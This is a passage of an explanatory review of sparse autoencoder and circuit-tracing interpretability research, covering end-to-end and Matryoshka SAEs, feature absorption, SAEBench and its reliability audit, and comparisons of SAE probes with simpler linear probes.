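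Merging steps can also mislead. If the model actually passes through a series of Copenhagen features that reinforce one another, the shorter graph hides this. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

The graphs are least informative when the important computation happens in attention. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the induction step, in which an attention head finds the name by matching the word before it. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could count as a step back from earlier methods, and they found that the gap made their graphs "essentially useless" in some cases.

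In May 2025 Anthropic released a version for open models. Michael Hanna, who had led the original greater-than study, wrote the software with Mateusz Piotrowski, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Both were in the Anthropic Fellows program, which is separate from MATS. Lin and Tigges's team built the display on Neuronpedia. The graphs for Google's Gemma model use transcoders from the Gemma Scope project.

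### A circuit for learning from examples

Another pair of MATS scholars used attention SAEs and transcoders together. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied how Gemma-1 2B picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the model predicts "slow". Earlier researchers had averaged the residual stream at the arrows across many such prompts. Adding this average, called a task vector, to the residual stream on a prompt with no examples makes the model perform the task.

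Passing a task vector through an SAE activated more than ten features, most of them irrelevant, partly because a task vector is an average of many activations and is unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Kharlapenko and colleagues started with these features. They added the features' weighted sum to the model on prompts without examples, then adjusted the weights to make the right answers more likely while penalizing the weights' total size. This removed about 70% of the features without weakening the effect.

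Some of the remaining features seem to execute a task. About 90% of their activation in the prompts fell on the arrows, and in ordinary text one of them fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. The researchers then searched for what causes these features to activate and found a second group, which detects that the text has just completed an instance of the task. These detection features fire almost entirely on the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". Removing the detection features in layer 11 reduced the activity of the execution features in layer 12 for most tasks, though the link was unusually weak for two tasks.

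This explains part of the behavior. A circuit of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, preserved on average 60% of the model's performance on a task. The search covered only the last 8 of 18 layers. To disable a task, the researchers had to remove several hundred features, whereas a few dozen were enough in an earlier study of smaller models. They often saw several features competing for the same role, so the two groups probably simplify what the model does.

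### Training on the model's output

The dictionaries so far all learn to reproduce activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that this is the wrong goal. A feature can matter a great deal for reconstructing an activation and yet have little effect on the model's predictions, in which case an SAE wastes capacity on it. Their end-to-end SAE replaces the activation with its own output, lets the rest of the model run, and learns from the final predictions:

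Loss = KL(predictions with the SAE, original predictions) + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed. A second version also penalizes differences between the original activations and the new ones in all later layers. The researchers compared three SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, just before layer 6, that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

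| Training target | L0 | Live features | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (standard SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on predictions alone cut L0 by more than half, but it had a serious drawback for explaining the model. Activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE, so the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Two training runs from different random starting points also produced quite different features. The second version largely solved both problems and kept most of the reduction in L0. Its features scored at least as well as those of standard SAEs on automated interpretability tests.

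The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Giving the standard SAE twice as much data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably close the gap, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. One could object that the end-to-end SAEs were bound to score well on the rise in loss, which researchers already used to judge SAEs, because they were trained on almost the same quantity. Braun and colleagues reply that a good explanation should account for the model's performance, so optimizing for that directly makes sense. This is a fair defense of the second version but a weak one of the first, which accounts for the performance partly by changing how the model achieves it.

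MATS had a smaller share in this paper than in the others. Jordan Taylor, who listed MATS and the University of Queensland as affiliations, was the only MATS scholar among the four authors. The other three were at Apollo Research. Sharkey had the idea and designed most of the experiments, and Dan Braun led the analysis and the software. Taylor contributed substantially to both and led the automated comparison of interpretability.

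## Testing whether the features are sound and useful

Braun and colleagues judged their SAEs by the rise in the model's loss. Most papers turned that rise into a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. Suppose the normal loss is 3.3 and the SAE raises it to 3.6, roughly as in the worst layer of Bloom's GPT-2 set. If zeros raise the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 6.4/6.7, or about 96%, of the loss added by zeroing. If zeros raise the loss only to 5, the same SAE scores 82%.

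### The dispute over loss recovered

Critics object that this baseline is far too easy. Putting zeros in the residual stream halfway through a model wrecks it, so a mediocre reconstruction can still score over 90%. The percentage also obscures how much a small rise in loss matters. Language models improve slowly as training compute increases, so a rise of a few tenths can be equivalent to losing most of that compute. In the usual example, inserting the reconstruction from OpenAI's SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, according to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025). One critic guessed that the equivalent figure for most other SAEs would be between 1% and 10%, or worse.

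More fundamentally, critics worry that an SAE that loses this much may not have found the quantities the model computes with. A good fit on a few kinds of prompt would not show that it had, because many wrong decompositions also fit a narrow set of texts.

Nanda accepted most of this. He preferred to report the change in loss rather than the percentage, and thought that nobody really knew how to evaluate an SAE. But he pointed out that converting a loss into compute requires a suitable scaling curve, which is hard to find, and he guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute. He wanted researchers to judge SAEs by what they help people do. The compute comparison shows that the reconstruction is missing a lot, but researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether the features the SAE did find are right.

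### Models that play board games

Some of the true features of a chess-playing model are easy to guess, because the model must keep track of the pieces. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on written records of chess games and the other on records of Othello games. The records list only the moves, but earlier work had shown that both models represent the position on the board. The researchers therefore had a list of features to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such piece-and-square features, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

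The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single SAE feature that best detects each property of the board, then averaged the results. For board reconstruction, they tested whether the features together reveal the position. They selected features that were right at least 95% of the time about some property in 1,000 games, and tested them on another 1,000. Both scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize false alarms as well as misses. For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labeled activations.

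| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs picked up something the models had learned, since they did very badly on models with random weights, but they missed information that the probes could recover. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features represent arrangements of several pieces rather than one piece on one square. Such features lower coverage but are not necessarily a fault, because the researchers chose the properties used to measure coverage, and the model may group them differently.

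SAEs with 8,192 features also did better on the new scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were about the same on the old ones, L0 and loss recovered. The paper's acknowledgments name several funders but not MATS, so its connection to the program is weaker than that of most work described here.

### Whether there is a right set of features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that bigger dictionaries do not simply come closer to a complete list of the model's features. By "canonical units" they meant a unique, complete set of parts that cannot be divided further.

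To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction carries information that SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they treated a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

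By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second smallest SAE were new, so small SAEs do miss some features. One of the new features fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar feature.

Another problem with large dictionaries is that they can learn combinations of features as single features. For example, if a model represents three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one per object, such as "blue square". The penalty on active features favors the nine combinations even if the model treats color and shape separately.

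The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was shown only the descriptions of the parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

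This is good evidence that many features overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence about what the basic units are. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Like any other SAE, a meta-SAE is also trained to favor short descriptions, and a direction can be written as a sum of parts even if the model doesn't compute with those parts. Leask and colleagues did not claim to have found the right units, and were unsure whether any exist. They advised trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

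### Absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, is hard to notice because the broad feature remains but stops firing in some cases that a narrower feature has taken over. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature doesn't fire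 on "Lily", which has its own feature. Someone who relied on the broad feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a perpendicular "Lily" direction, each of length one. If each direction has its own feature, the feature activations sum to 2. If the Lily feature instead points along the combined direction, it can reconstruct the same vector by itself with an activation of √2, about 1.4. The second solution has a lower sparsity penalty, provided that the female feature stays off.

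A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, removes much of this incentive. It orders its features and makes the first few reconstruct the activation without the rest:

Loss = Σ ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖²

The sum runs over several dictionary sizes m. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. In the example, suppose the female feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the Lily feature does not. The smallest dictionary's squared error for "Lily" is now 2 with the female feature off and 1 with it on.

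This SAE controls L0 with BatchTopK, a rule Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had introduced in 2024, rather than with the older penalty on the sum of activations. OpenAI's TopK design keeps a fixed number of features on every token. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit. Google DeepMind's designs address the older penalty's tendency to shrink activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, chooses the active features separately from estimating their strengths.

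The Matryoshka SAE greatly reduced absorption, the problem it was designed to address. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature on average to capture a word's first letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The absorption test also covers only first letters, where the right answer is obvious, so it might not predict how often absorption affects the subtler concepts that safety researchers care about.

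### SAEBench and its reliability

Many of these comparisons used SAEBench, a shared set of tests that came out in preliminary form in December 2024. In the full *SAEBench* paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text almost as well from the reconstruction |
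| Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a feature's description where it will fire |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to detect a given concept |
| Feature absorption | First-letter features have few gaps |
| RAVEL | Changing features can move Paris to Japan without changing its language |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |
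| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few features rids a biased classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting one class's features harms only that class's classifier |

SAEBench tests sparse autoencoders on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of them, mostly at an L0 between 40 and 200. Their reconstruction was slightly worse, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. One of the paper's 15 authors gave MATS as an affiliation.

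*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which lists MATS among its affiliations, audited six tests from the suite and found some of them poor. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Targeted probe perturbation, with 50 features deleted, gave an average score of 0.094, but the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. With 500 features deleted, scores on both this test and spurious correlation removal got worse as an SAE trained, wrongly suggesting that an untrained SAE was better.

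Chanin also needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate, so he used *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. It is a more realistic version of the experiment Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did at Conjecture. Some features fire far more often than others, and many form hierarchies in which a narrow feature can fire only when its broader parent does. On this data, spurious correlation removal tended to give better SAEs lower scores when it deleted many features.

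These were two of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had won, so those two wins are now weak evidence in their favor. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, and the large drop in absorption still stands. He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three random seeds each and found that most measures could not distinguish the four. Small improvements reported in the literature may therefore be noise.

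The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five. It came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had collected the datasets for that paper to test whether SAEs beat simpler methods.

### Sparse probing against strong baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues did this work at MATS. Each dataset consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained probes to predict the answer from the activation at the last token. For an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on those. For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the activation, using five standard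 methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

The researchers tested whether having SAE probes as an option helps someone who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new examples. This avoided overstating the SAEs' performance by trying many of them and reporting only the best. With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

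The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor, since a short list of meaningful features should make it harder to learn an accidental pattern. They tested four such conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with one answer making up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples.
- A shift between training and test data, such as a change of language.

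SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of the settings tested. For mislabeled and shifted data, where validation data would be misleading, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was often worse on shifted data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Its automatically generated label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it worked less well in French.

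Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and their baseline did the same with the raw activations. That baseline is weak because single coordinates of the residual stream mean little. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes the whole text but kept the baselines on the last token, the SAEs' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. With a better baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, it fell to 8.7%.

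A more encouraging result came from a feature for ungrammatical text, which often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset and was often right. Logistic regression could find the mislabeled sentences too, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on them. This may be because the feature had learned about grammar without the faulty labels.

The study is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept when one already has labels for it. It provides less evidence about using them for discovery, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. The researchers also noted that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only a little.

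### How the laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, scoring 0.999 even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. SAE probes did worse, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

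Defenders of SAEs replied that some of the disappointing evidence should lower hopes for interpretability in general, not for SAEs in particular. Nanda, who led the team, still thought SAEs were good for discovery and suggesting hypotheses. Bussmann and colleagues were more hopeful. Absorption had looked like a fundamental flaw but had yielded to a simple change in training, so they thought other flaws might too.

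Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs it had trained with the Matryoshka technique. Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities in 2026 and introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary text and then reconstruct it from that description. The text replaces the list of features that an SAE would give.

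By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They warn that a useful feature doesn't prove how the model works, because editing the feature can change an answer through a route the model did not use before the edit. They also describe a test of controlling the language of a model's replies, in which directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5 and the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

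Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. When the goal is to control a model, they recommend trying directions taken directly from its activations before training an SAE. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can reuse its features across many questions or do not yet know what they are looking for.
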